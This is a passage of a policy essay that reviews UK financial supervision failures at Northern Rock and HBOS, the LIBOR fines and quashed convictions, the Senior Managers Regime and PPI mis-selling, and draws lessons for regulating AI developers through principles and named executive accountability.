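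The supervisors also wrote very little down. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reported that the auditors found agendas for five of the meetings but a typed record of only part of one. As the bank's business became riskier, the team did not enter the new risks in the FSA's database, where more senior staff might have noticed them. Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, the FSA's list of actions a firm must take to reduce its risks.

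The best opportunity to question Northern Rock's business model came in February 2006, when an FSA panel formally reviewed the bank. The FSA's procedures did not require supervisors to give the panel any developed financial analysis, so they gave it none. An analysis might have compared the bank with its peers and drawn attention to its ambitious growth targets, low margins and dependence on markets, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The finance director's approaching retirement was one issue the FSA did single out for close attention.

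The supervisory team proposed another full review in two years, but FSA managers chose three. This probably made little difference, because a two-year interval would have put the next review in February 2008, five months after the run. The FSA needed somebody to keep watching between reviews, and the auditors found that the supervisors did not properly understand that this was part of their job.

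Staffing explains some of this. A department that dealt mainly with insurance companies supervised Northern Rock until June 2006. The bank then moved to a team whose only other major company was an insurer, and was not supervised alongside other banks until February 2007. Three successive heads of department were responsible for it, and none of them met its senior management. The manager and lead associate did not change, however, so turnover cannot be the whole explanation. Over four years the FSA had also cut 20 staff from the department that oversaw big banks, while takeover bids and new capital rules added to its work. The auditors concluded that these pressures had "squeezed out" some basic supervision, notably of liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes when it falls due.

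The auditors supported the FSA's general approach and said the main problem was how staff had applied it. They described Northern Rock as an extreme case. The FSA's Board reaffirmed its commitment to principles and said better supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome, according to the press release *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, carried by Mondo Visione. A supervisor who had challenged the bank in 2005 might have persuaded it to grow more slowly or keep more assets it could sell in a crisis, though no British supervisor could have reopened the wholesale markets in August 2007.

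### HBOS

HBOS is a better test of the FSA's general approach, because the way it was supervised was much closer to normal. Halifax, a large mortgage lender, merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form the group. Its total assets grew from £477bn in 2004 to £690bn in 2008, partly through risky lending on commercial property. Loans to customers grew by about 10 per cent a year and deposits by only 5 per cent, so HBOS borrowed more and more from wholesale markets. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, HBOS could get little except overnight loans. It later recognised £52.6bn of losses on its loans and securities for 2008 to 2011.

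The FSA had identified many of the weaknesses years earlier, including the property loans, the unusual way HBOS's Corporate Division approved credit, the shortage of technical expertise at the top of the group's risk department and the reliance on wholesale funding. In 2004 it commissioned a skilled person's review of the bank's risk management from the accountancy firm PwC. But the FCA and PRA found that the FSA did not keep up the pressure on HBOS. From late 2005 the supervision team judged that the bank had good controls and an "open and cooperative" relationship with the FSA.

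Principle 11 sensibly requires banks to be open with their regulator, but a cooperative bank can still make terrible loans. The FSA treated HBOS's behaviour towards its supervisors as a reason to rely on its managers, and so it relied on them about the loans too.

The FSA would list a bank's problems, tell the bank to fix them, and then ask it to confirm that it had finished. How thoroughly supervisors checked depended on how far they trusted the bank's management and how serious they thought the problem was. In late 2005, managers had supervisors remove several items from HBOS's list to make better use of limited staff, and progress on those items then seems to have slowed. The FSA did not think it was supervisors' job to criticise a bank's business model, and warned staff against becoming "shadow directors".

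The FSA relied on people who knew less about banking than one might expect. Only one of the twelve non-executive directors who served on HBOS's board between 2004 and 2008 had a background in banking, and that director joined in May 2007. Both chief executives in that period had limited banking experience.

The bank's risk data were also poor. Much of the Corporate Division's loan book had out-of-date risk ratings or none at all. This mattered more under Basel II, an international capital agreement that allowed large banks, with their regulator's permission, to use their own models to estimate credit risk. Those models were not much use unless the bank had rated its loans properly. The supervision team prioritised preparing HBOS for Basel II, and the Corporate Division found the change difficult. The FCA and PRA suggest that more sceptical supervisors might have asked whether those difficulties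 pointed to wider failings in risk management.

The team's other main priorities included the Treating Customers Fairly campaign. Liquidity became the top priority only after Northern Rock had failed. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards compared the FSA to a "dog barking up the wrong tree" in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013). Principles were partly to blame, because a principles-based campaign took up time that supervisors could have spent on HBOS's funding. Basel II, which was among the most rule-heavy parts of financial regulation, also took up that time.

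The FCA and PRA think tougher supervision before the crisis could have led to a different outcome. Such supervision would have required more staff with more experience, and active support from the FSA's leaders. Instead, the supervision team changed manager three times in the period, and fairly junior staff had to challenge the executives of one of the country's biggest banks.

### Who was punished

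In March 2009 the FSA began investigating Peter Cummings, who had run the Corporate Division. More than two years later it began a second investigation, into Bank of Scotland's control of that division. In 2012 it fined Cummings £500,000 and banned him from senior banking jobs. He was the only executive on the board to receive such a penalty, according to Littleton Chambers' *HBOS report risky business*.

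The case rested on a broad duty, Principle 3. Using that principle's wording, the FSA found in its final notice that the bank had failed to organise its affairs "responsibly and effectively, with adequate risk management systems", and that Cummings was knowingly concerned in that failure. The principle therefore covered HBOS's weaknesses and was clear enough to support a fine, and the FSA could have used it much earlier to demand changes.

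The regulators later appointed a barrister, Andrew Green, to examine the FSA's enforcement decisions. His *Report into the FSA's enforcement actions following the failure of HBOS* (2015) concluded that the FSA had investigated too narrowly and that its decision-making was materially flawed. Green called the former chief executive Andy Hornby "the obvious person" to investigate. By then it was too late to fine anyone else (Financial Reporter, *FSA's HBOS investigation was materially flawed*). When the FSA first considered the case, it had to issue a formal warning within two years of learning of misconduct.

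Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive from 2007 to 2012, told Green that the organisation had been "stretched almost to breaking point", according to Mortgage Solutions' *Former FSA employee admits those to blame for HBOS collapse were let off* (2015). Several other important institutions were failing at the same time, which may explain why the FSA moved slowly, but not why it chose to investigate one executive and not the chief executive. The FCA and PRA opened investigations into other former managers in January 2016, as the Bank of England records, and did not conclude them until August 2022, almost fourteen years after HBOS failed.

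### The FSA changes its approach

In October 2007, a month after the run on Northern Rock, Sants argued that the market turmoil underlined the benefits of principles-based regulation, because a regulator could apply principles faster than it could write new rules (Hamilton, 2007). By March 2009, Sants was saying that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation* also quotes Sants as calling it "illusory" to suggest that the FSA could operate on principles alone.

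Under Sants's proposals, the FSA would still judge firms on "the outcomes and consequences of their actions", as Risk.net reported in *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*, rather than go back to a regime of detailed rules. The main change was that supervisors would take less on trust. Under what Sants called the "intensive supervisory model", they would make judgements about a firm's future instead of waiting for visible problems. The FSA planned to hire 280 more specialists and supervisors by the end of 2009, a 30 per cent increase in capacity, according to Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009). By 2010 it was analysing banks' business models in more depth and using severe stress tests to decide how much capital they needed.

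The researchers who want to supervise AI developers by principles are proposing something much more like this than like the FSA's approach before 2007.

The FSA published *The Turner Review* (2009), by its new chairman, Adair Turner, in the same month as Sants's speech. The review recommended more and better bank capital, buffers built up in good times, tighter regulation of liquidity and a different approach to supervision. InsureReinsure reported that Turner thought failure to look at the financial system as a whole had done far more to cause the crisis than failures in supervising individual firms. As FSA chairman, he had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, but banks got into trouble in several countries at once, and better supervision of Northern Rock would not have prevented that.

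### Were principles to blame?

HBOS was already pursuing rapid growth by 2004, and the FSA's supervisors held no close and continuous meetings with Northern Rock in 2005. The FSA increased its emphasis on principles only from early 2006 and published its policy paper in April 2007, so that shift alone does not explain the banks' collapse.

Defenders of principles also point out that detailed international rules governed bank capital. In June 2007 HBOS reported total capital of 12 per cent, well above the regulatory minimum. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that it broke the capital requirements from 2004 until it failed. Yet at the end of 2007 its shareholders' equity was only about 3.3 per cent of its assets.

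The two percentages are so different mainly because the capital rules weighted assets by risk. Suppose a bank has £100 of mortgages and £6 of capital, and the rules count each pound of mortgage as 50p. The bank's capital ratio is £6 divided by £50, or 12 per cent, even though a 6 per cent fall in the value of the mortgages would wipe out its capital. Banks could also count some instruments other than shares as capital. HBOS had assets of £667bn at the end of 2007, so its equity was roughly £22bn, less than half of its later losses.

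The liquidity rules were no better. HBOS aimed to hold enough liquid assets to cover a month of wholesale withdrawals, a much stricter standard than the regulator's. But in 2004 its board decided to hold mostly loan-backed securities, typically with the highest credit rating, instead of mostly government bonds. In the crisis HBOS could not readily sell these securities or borrow against them. A rule requiring a month's worth of liquid assets might therefore not have saved HBOS unless the rule-writers had also foreseen which assets would stop being liquid.

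This shows that detailed rules failed, but not that principles would have worked. In *Banking Crisis*, the Treasury Committee agreed that the Basel capital rules had not worked and thought they had arguably made things worse by distracting leading experts. It wanted capital requirements to rest as far as possible on simple rules, and did not conclude that supervisors should have more discretion. Those rules would include a leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total assets relative to its capital without relying on risk weights. A strict enough leverage ratio would have restrained HBOS even if its supervisors had been timid or badly informed.

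Black (2010) writes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the crisis gave principles-based regulation a "severe battering" and that detailed rules "did not fare much better". Supporters of principles had always expected detailed rules to fail and had presented principles as the better alternative, so they most need to explain the failure of principles.

Defenders of principles-based regulation could reply that the FSA never fully practised it. The theory requires a continuing conversation between regulator and firm, and the FSA met Northern Rock only eight times in more than two and a half years. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it can also excuse any failure. If principles only work with generous staffing, confident supervisors and political support, a government that cannot provide those things should not rely on them.

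On balance, the principles were a fairly minor cause. They did not create either bank's dependence on wholesale markets, and they gave the FSA grounds to object to it. The regulatory dividend did more damage, because it gave the FSA a reason to check a bank less if it trusted the bank's managers. The FSA presented the dividend as part of principles-based regulation, so critics had some reason for blaming the whole policy.

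### When the regulator defers to the firm

HBOS's executives had more information about their bank than the FSA did, but that did not mean they understood the risks better. Executives who have to meet growth targets are poorly placed to notice when growth is the problem. HBOS's board saw wholesale funding mainly as a possible limit on growth, whereas a regulator should have seen it as a threat to the bank's survival.

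A regulator can also see inside several firms at once and compare them, which a single firm cannot do. Northern Rock's funding looked most clearly unusual when compared with that of other banks. At the end of 2007, HBOS had lent £170 for every £100 of customer deposits, far more than its main high-street competitors, and supervisors could have asked why without understanding every property loan. The FSA wasted much of this advantage at Northern Rock by sending its review panel no serious comparison with other banks.

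The FSA also could not safely assume that somebody else had checked HBOS. In 2007 most stockbrokers' reports still recommended buying the bank's shares, and its internal auditors sometimes improved a department's rating because it had promised to do better. In their recommendations, the FCA and PRA warned bank executives not to assume that their controls were adequate just because regulators had not intervened. The FSA had made much the same mistake by taking HBOS's confidence in its own controls as evidence that they worked.

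The case for supervising AI developers by principles depends on regulators judging a company's practices well. HBOS's supervisors often did. They identified the bank's main weaknesses, wrote some of them down and then accepted its word that it was dealing with them. More expertise would have helped, but they also needed managers who would back them in a dispute with a profitable bank while the economy was growing and ministers were asking for lighter regulation.

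## LIBOR and the Senior Managers Regime

The FSA knew about many of HBOS's weaknesses and did too little about them. By contrast, it was unaware for years that traders at several banks were manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. It had no specific rule against this, but it could still fine the banks under its Principles.

### How banks set the rate

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set the interest on loans and mortgages. Traders used it to settle derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. By 2012 contracts worth well over $300 trillion depended on it. EURIBOR was the equivalent rate for the euro.

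The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade body, ran LIBOR. Every working day it asked a panel of banks what rate they could borrow at from other banks just before 11am. The US dollar panel had 16 banks. Thomson Reuters, the BBA's agent, threw out the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight.

The answers were opinions, because a bank had often not borrowed the relevant sum that morning. The employee who sent in its rate, known as a submitter, had to judge from recent deals, related markets and what brokers said. Several answers could be reasonable on the same day, as Lord Leggatt (2025) explained in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, a Supreme Court judgment on two traders' convictions. But the bank might also have billions of dollars at stake in the result.

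Discarding the extreme answers limited how far one bank could move the rate, but one bank could still move it. Suppose a trading desk has to pay three months' interest at LIBOR on $80bn. Each basis point (one hundredth of a percentage point) costs the desk $80bn × 0.0001 × ¼, or $2m. Suppose also that four banks submit 4.89 per cent, eight banks, including the desk's own, submit 4.91 and four submit 4.93.

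| What the desk's bank does | Published rate (%) | What the desk saves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Submits 4.91, its honest view | 4.91 | nothing |
| Submits 4.90 | 4.90875 | $250,000 |
| Submits 4.80 | 4.9075 | $500,000 |
| Submits 4.80 and persuades another of the eight to do the same | 4.905 | $1m |

If the bank submits 4.80, its answer drops out of the average and one of the 4.89s replaces it. Submitting 4.00 would have the same effect, so a trader who wants to move the average further needs help from people at other banks.

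The $80bn comes from a real email. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) to Barclays, a trader at the bank asked for a very low rate in March 2006 because the desk had about 80 billion depending on it. A second trader, who had also asked for a low rate, checked with the submitter on the day, and the submitter replied, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting."

The gain from a single request could also be very small, though traders could ask again the next day. In November 2005 a Deutsche Bank submitter raised a one-month rate from 4.29 to 4.295 per cent to help colleagues who were due to receive interest on about $15bn. Leggatt calculated that this moved the published rate from 4.29 to 4.29063, which would have been worth just under $8,000.

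### What Barclays did

The FSA counted at least 257 requests for favourable rate submissions from at least 14 Barclays traders between January 2005 and June 2009, covering dollar, euro and yen rates. One trader shouted across the desk to check that no colleague wanted the rate moved the other way. Another set calendar reminders to make requests. A trader at a different bank, pleased with a dollar submission, promised to open a bottle of Bollinger.

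The FSA compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays then submitted, and about 70 per cent of the submissions were consistent with the request. Some would have matched by chance, but one submitter admitted shifting rates by a basis point or two to help the traders. The emails leave little doubt that other submitters did the same, although one of them denied it.

From September 2007 some managers also wanted false submissions because, in the financial crisis, a high submission suggested that a bank was struggling to borrow. The press had noticed that Barclays' submissions were high. Senior managers worried about the coverage, and less senior managers told submitters to lower their figures, a practice that became known as lowballing. The FSA could not establish where the instructions had started. In December 2007 a submitter who was submitting 5.30 per cent while paying 5.40 in the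 market complained to a manager that the panel was "contributing patently false rates". In October 2008 submitters heard a garbled account of a telephone call with the Bank of England and believed that it wanted lower figures, although it had not asked for them.

Barclays was probably not the worst offender. It believed other banks were understating their borrowing costs by more, and its own LIBOR submissions stayed among the highest on the panel.

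### The case under the Principles

Neither submitting rates to LIBOR nor running it was a regulated activity, and the FSA's *Internal Audit report* (2013) added that manipulation was unlikely to count as market abuse under the law of the time. The Principles still applied to how an authorised bank behaved. On 27 June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5m, reduced from £85m because the bank settled early. It found breaches of three Principles:

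- **Principle 5, on proper standards of market conduct.** Barclays let its traders' positions and its press coverage influence its submissions, and its traders tried to influence other banks' submissions too. The BBA had asked about the cost of borrowing and nothing else.
- **Principle 3, on management and control.** Until December 2009 Barclays had no controls specific to its submissions. It did not train submitters or monitor odd figures, and it signed new BBA terms in 2009 without changing anything.
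- **Principle 2, on skill, care and diligence.** Staff took concerns about LIBOR to the compliance department three times, and it mishandled all three. In September 2007 a senior manager warned that submitters should not know the traders' positions. Compliance agreed to write a policy, then decided that no barrier was necessary, without speaking to the submitters.

The LIBOR cases are the strongest evidence in the FSA's record for regulating by principles. The FSA had not thought to regulate LIBOR when it wrote its rulebook, and a regulator with only specific rules would have had to ask Parliament for a new law, which could not have punished earlier misconduct.

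When a grateful trader promised to write a LIBOR submitter's name "in golden letters" in a future book, the submitter replied that he would rather not be in any book, which suggests he knew the conduct was improper. The usual objection, that a firm cannot fairly be punished for breaking a duty whose meaning it learns afterwards, therefore has little force here.

The FSA could also judge the banks' conduct against the BBA's published definition of the rate, which every panel bank knew. A regulator enforcing a general duty of safety against an AI developer would have a much easier case if it could point to a similarly definite standard, such as a test procedure the industry had already accepted.

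### The other fines

The FSA and FCA went on to fine five more banking groups and two brokers.

| Firm | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---:|
| Barclays | June 2012 | £59.5m |
| UBS | December 2012 | £160m |
| Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) | February 2013 | £87.5m |
| ICAP (broker) | September 2013 | £14m |
| Rabobank | October 2013 | £105m |
| Martin Brokers | May 2014 | £0.63m |
| Lloyds and Bank of Scotland | July 2014 | £105m |
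| Deutsche Bank | April 2015 | £227m |

The FCA puts the total at over £757m. That slightly overstates the fines for LIBOR, because £70m of the Lloyds fine was for trying to reduce the fees the group owed for a taxpayer-backed support scheme (Financial Planning Today, *Lloyds hit with fines totalling £218m for serious misconduct*).

UBS and RBS, like Barclays, breached Principles 3 and 5. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* to RBS, the bank made corrupt payments of at least £199,000 to two brokerage firms to win influence with them, and one manager took part in the manipulation.

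RBS had also wrongly assured the FSA that its LIBOR controls were adequate, an attestation the FSA had required from every panel bank after reviewing submissions in early 2011. Four years after Northern Rock, the FSA was still relying on banks to say whether their own controls worked, though this time it checked the claim and punished the bank. Deutsche Bank's fine was so large partly because the bank had misled the regulator. The bank also destroyed, apparently by mistake, 482 tapes of telephone calls that the FCA had ordered it to keep, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA and US regulators hit Deutsche with 1.7bn in fines*.

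### Why the FSA found out so late

The traders' requests went back to at least January 2005. The FSA learned of them only because it and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) began asking banks about lowballing in 2008. The banks had to search their emails and found the traders' messages.

The American authorities also imposed much larger penalties. Barclays paid $200m to the CFTC and $160m to the US Department of Justice, according to the FSA's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings*. Together, these penalties were roughly four times the British fine at the exchange rate of the time. Deutsche Bank's settlements with all authorities came to $3.5bn, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The End of LIBOR*, and the FCA's share was about a tenth of that. It is hard to say how much of the deterrent came from the Principles and how much from American law.

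After the Barclays case, the FSA's chairman asked its internal auditors what it had known. They searched 17 million records from January 2007 to May 2009 and read the 97,000 that mentioned LIBOR or EURIBOR. None referred to manipulation by traders. They found 74 sets of communications relevant to lowballing, 26 of which mentioned it directly. In one, from April 2008, a Barclays manager told the FSA that the bank was "not clean clean, but clean in principle". The auditors concluded that the FSA had been "too narrowly focused". Its staff were busy trying to keep banks solvent, and they thought of LIBOR as the BBA's job.

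That second reason is a problem for supporters of principles-based regulation. The Principles covered LIBOR all along, but supervisors decided where to look partly based on what was inside the regulatory perimeter. A broad duty lets a regulator punish conduct it had not foreseen, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for that conduct.

In its response to the audit, the FSA (2013) argued that catching the traders in the act might have required supervisors to sit in several dealing rooms at once. This is true, but supervisors did not need to overhear a trader to notice that banks were submitting the rates used to calculate LIBOR while holding large positions whose value depended on it. They could then have asked how each bank separated the staff who submitted rates from the traders who held those positions, which Barclays did not do at all.

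The government did not think the Principles were enough. From April 2013, submitting to LIBOR and administering it became regulated activities and controlled functions, meaning jobs for which a person needs the regulator's approval. A new administrator had to monitor submissions, and Parliament made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement for the purpose of setting a benchmark. Wheatley, who led the government's review, had warned that without a specific regime the FSA had limited power to supervise LIBOR and punish abuses. The Principles therefore filled a gap until lawmakers could write rules, which is roughly the sequence Schuett and colleagues expect for AI.

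Principles should also encourage a firm to apply a lesson more widely than a rule would require, but Barclays did not do this after LIBOR. On 28 June 2012, the day after the bank's LIBOR fine, one of its traders abused the process that set the price of gold. The FCA fined Barclays £26m and said the bank's own investigation into LIBOR should already have led it to review its part in other benchmarks. The FCA later fined six banks a total of £1.4bn for failings in foreign exchange, some of which had continued after the first LIBOR cases.

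### The quashed convictions

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), a prosecuting agency independent of the FCA, charged 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR. Two pleaded guilty, juries convicted seven and the other 11 were acquitted. The best known defendant was Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, who received 14 years in prison, later cut to 11.

On 23 July 2025 the Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Hayes and of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader. Hayes admitted asking for submissions that suited his trading. His defence was that he wanted submitters to choose the most helpful figure from a range of honest ones, and never to give a rate they did not believe. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be honest. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong because a submitter's real opinion is a question of fact,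 which the jury should have decided.

Leggatt wrote that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either man. The court found the trials unfair, but did not find the conduct acceptable. The SFO said it would not seek retrials, and it did not oppose appeals by five more traders, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). The Court of Appeal quashed those convictions on 7 October 2026. Two days later it quashed that of Christian Bittar, formerly of Deutsche Bank, bringing the total quashed to eight of nine. Bittar had pleaded guilty but argued that he had done so on the wrong legal basis, as Harris-Davison (2026) reported in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*.

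This does not undermine the fines, because the FSA and FCA acted against firms under the Principles and did not have to prove fraud. The FSA's case against Barclays relied on reading the BBA's definition as excluding a bank's commercial interests, a reading Leggatt called "unimpeachable". The mistake was to treat the definition's meaning as proof of what a submitter believed.

The judgment makes it look harder to hold individuals to account under fraud law when the alleged lie is a slanted opinion. Prosecutors have to prove what the person actually thought, and someone who picked the convenient end of a reasonable range may have believed that answer was right.

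### Why Parliament turned to individuals

The fines were weak in a different way, because shareholders paid them. At Barclays, the FSA interviewed three managers who had some responsibility for the submissions desk and asked each of them who was supposed to ensure that the desk had adequate controls. Each gave a different answer, and none accepted that the job was theirs.

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in July 2012, within weeks of the Barclays fine. The commission concluded that senior bankers had too often escaped blame by saying they did not know what was happening, or that a committee had made the decision. Parliament legislated for the Senior Managers Regime in 2013, and it took effect for banks in March 2016. It was extended to insurers in December 2018 and to most other FCA-authorised firms in December 2019, with lighter requirements for small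 ones.

The regime has three main parts:

- **Approval in advance.** A firm cannot appoint a chief executive, finance director, head of risk or certain other senior managers until the regulator has approved them. The firm must first satisfy itself that the person is fit for the job.
- **A statement of responsibilities.** Each senior manager has a document setting out what they answer for. Larger firms also keep a map of how the responsibilities fit together, so that it is harder for anything to fall between two people.
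- **A duty to take reasonable steps.** If the firm breaks a requirement, the regulator can penalise the senior manager responsible for that part of the business if they failed to take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take.

The regulator has to prove that a manager failed to act reasonably, not just that something went wrong. Parliament originally reversed this burden of proof for banks, so that managers would have had to show that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the change before it took effect.

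If the regime had applied to Barclays in 2007, the FSA would have known which senior manager was responsible for LIBOR submissions. It could then have asked whether that person had separated submitters from traders, checked odd submissions or followed up complaints. In November 2008 a compliance officer emailed that Barclays should keep submitting the rates it actually saw, and assumed this would "nip it in the bud". The officer didn't speak to the submitters or to senior management, and a few days later a senior manager repeated the instruction to submit lower rates. Sending one email was probably not a reasonable step to stop an instruction that came from senior management.

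The duty is a principle, because what counts as "reasonable" depends on the circumstances, but it falls on a specific, named person. This combination seems sensible, because the LIBOR managers could argue about who was responsible for controls much more easily than they could have argued that having none was reasonable.

### How the regime has worked

The regulators have sanctioned few people under the Senior Managers Regime. The most prominent is Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him £1.8m and ban him from senior roles because he had approved a letter from Barclays to the FCA that misleadingly played down his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the fine to £1.1m.

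These were serious cases, but they concerned what Staley personally did and said. They are weak evidence of whether the regime can hold an executive responsible for a badly run department, which was the problem at Barclays in 2007. A better example is the case of Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the retail bank TSB. TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the bank managed its main supplier properly. TSB itself had already paid £48.65m in fines.

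The small number of cases could mean that managers now behave better, or that the duty is hard to enforce. When the PRA surveyed firms for an evaluation in 2020, about 95 per cent said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group of banks without the regime. The paperwork plausibly does some good by itself, because an executive who has signed a statement of responsibilities has a reason to find out what their department is doing, even if a fine is unlikely.

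Firms have complained mainly about cost and delay. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed halving the regime's burden, with fewer roles needing advance approval and faster decisions on those that still did. Firms must also certify each year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs. The Treasury proposed removing this requirement from legislation and letting the regulators write more flexible rules instead. The proposals kept named responsibilities and the duty to take reasonable steps, the parts of the regime that address what went wrong over LIBOR.

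### An equivalent for AI developers

California's SB 1047 contained a modest version of this idea. The bill would have required a developer to designate senior personnel to make sure that its staff followed its safety protocol. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement of compliance. But the bill did not require a regulator to approve these people, and it did not create a personal duty to take reasonable steps. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

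A fuller equivalent of the British regime might look something like this:

| Executive | Would answer for | One reasonable step |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decisions to release a model or use it inside the company | Record the reasons for overruling any safety objection |
| Head of safety testing | Whether the tests could reveal dangerous capabilities | Log every request from product staff to change a test or its result |
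| Head of security | Protecting models from theft | Hire outsiders to attempt a break-in, and fix what they find |
| Head of regulatory affairs | The accuracy of reports to the regulator | Check reports against internal records and ask the testers whether they agree |

The second row draws most on LIBOR. Like a LIBOR submission, a developer's statement that its model lacks some dangerous ability is an expert judgement by employees of a company with a lot of money at stake, and there may be a range of defensible answers. A company could consistently choose the test conditions that make its model look safest without reporting a number that anyone disbelieved. Fraud would be very difficult to prove, but it would be easier to show that an executive had let commercial staff pressure the testers, or had ignored a tester who complained.

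The scheme would be cheap to run. Ten developers with four named executives each would need only 40 approvals, plus approvals for any replacements. The regulator would still need to know enough to recognise a poor candidate, because approving everyone developers proposed would falsely reassure the public.

It is harder to decide what steps are reasonable while safety practices are still new. Abarca's successors in banking can draw on decades of experience with computer suppliers, but a head of safety testing may be using methods that are a few months old. A regulator could begin with failures that do not depend on the science, which were much of what went wrong at Barclays. Examples include hiding a test result, misleading officials and leaving a known problem with nobody in charge of it.

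Personal liability might also discourage good people from taking safety jobs, especially if they expected to be blamed for their superiors' decisions. The chief executive should therefore be accountable for releases. A head of safety whom the chief executive can overrule should be accountable for the quality of their advice, and the regulator should be able to read that advice.

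## Payment protection insurance and car finance

The banks that submitted LIBOR rates had a published definition to follow, but lenders that sold payment protection insurance (PPI) and car loans were subject to general standards, whose requirements were easier to dispute. The courts settled the main questions for both products years after most of the sales, and billions of pounds of compensation depended on their rulings.

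### How lenders sold PPI

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered a borrower's loan repayments if the borrower could not make them, for example because of illness. Lenders sold it in large volumes between about 1990 and 2009, usually with the loan. It could suit someone with a steady job and few savings. But many policies excluded self-employed people or existing medical conditions, and lenders often sold policies to people who could never have claimed on them.

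The worst policies had a single premium, which the lender added in full to the loan and charged interest on. A £1,000 premium on a five-year loan at 10 per cent would cost the borrower about £1,260. A borrower who repaid the loan early might get back much less than the unused share of the premium. Some policies also ended before the loan did.

The FSA took over regulation of insurance sales in January 2005. It applied its Principles to these sales and also wrote detailed rules, which required sellers to give customers a written summary of the policy and tell them reading it was important.

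### Five years of warnings

Citizens Advice, a charity that advises the public, formally complained about PPI to the Office of Fair Trading in September 2005. The FSA reviewed firms' sales, repeatedly reminded them of its standards and fined some of them. The Competition Commission also investigated the market.

In July 2008 the chairman of the Financial Ombudsman Service wrote to the chairman of the FSA, reporting widespread failures to follow the FSA's rules and insurance law. The letter said that the people complaining were a tiny fraction of those entitled to compensation. Less confident customers might never complain, so the ombudsman's board thought individual complaints were the wrong way to deal with "a systemic problem". *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*, the High Court judgment on the banks' later legal challenge, quotes the letter (Ouseley, 2011).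 In the year to March 2009 the ombudsman upheld 89 per cent of PPI complaints.

The FSA consulted twice and published its measures in August 2010. They had three parts:

- **Rules on handling complaints.** If a sale had a substantial flaw, the firm had to assume that the customer would not have bought the policy, unless it had evidence to the contrary. Flaws included putting pressure on the customer and failing to make clear that the insurance was optional.
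- **An open letter.** This listed common failings in PPI sales and linked each one to the Principles or to other requirements.
- **Guidance on customers who had not complained.** Firms had to look for the causes of the complaints they received and consider compensating other people affected.

These measures came almost five years after the Citizens Advice complaint. The FSA later admitted that "stronger action sooner could have limited the growth of the problem", according to Parliament's page on its inquiry into *Financial services mis-selling*. The FSA already had general duties that covered the sales, so it had the power to act.

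### The banks' case in court

The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to declare the measures unlawful. It first argued that a breach of a Principle could not entitle customers to compensation, because they could not sue over such a breach. Ouseley replied that the law prevented customers from suing and did nothing else. He also thought that an ombudsman who ignored the Principles would fail in the duty to decide what was fair and reasonable.

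The second argument matters more to a regulator that mixes principles and rules. The banks said the FSA had written its detailed selling rules to put Principles 6, 7 and 9 into practice, as far as it thought appropriate. They argued that a Principle could help interpret an unclear rule or apply to an activity that had no rules, but that where the FSA had made specific rules, a bank that followed them had done everything those three Principles required.

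The concern behind this was reasonable. The FSA had to consult on new rules and publish an analysis of their costs and benefits. Firms would benefit less from that process if the regulator could add requirements by reinterpreting a Principle. Firms had also trained their sales staff to follow the rules as written.

Ouseley thought the banks had the relationship between the rules and the Principles backwards, and called the Principles "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". The FSA had never tried to write a complete code, and the industry had not wanted one. The FSA's Handbook said that the rules did not cover everything the Principles required. The banks did not dispute the FSA's power to arrange its requirements this way. A firm therefore had to follow both the rules and the Principles.

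In oral sales, for example, the rules required a written summary and a spoken reminder to read it, but did not cover the rest of the sales pitch. A salesperson could praise the policy without mentioning any exclusions and still comply by giving the summary and reminder. The FSA said that a salesperson who described the benefits also had to give a fair account of the limitations. Ouseley accepted that this went further than the rules but found no contradiction, because a salesperson could easily meet both requirements.

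The FSA pointed to other gaps that the banks' argument would open. For example, no specific selling rule prohibited a firm from selling PPI to somebody it knew could never claim. The banks answered that Principle 1, on integrity, would cover such a sale. Ouseley was unpersuaded, because the banks gained little by excluding the other Principles if Principle 1 was broad enough to fill all the gaps, and customers would lose protection if it was not.

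The judgment has limits. The FSA accepted that it could not use a Principle to contradict a rule, for example by requiring something the rule forbade. The ombudsman has more freedom and can give a Principle priority over a conflicting rule if that is fair and reasonable. An ombudsman who finds against a firm that followed the rules must say so and give reasons. Ouseley noticed that the sample decisions shown to the court did not clearly do this.

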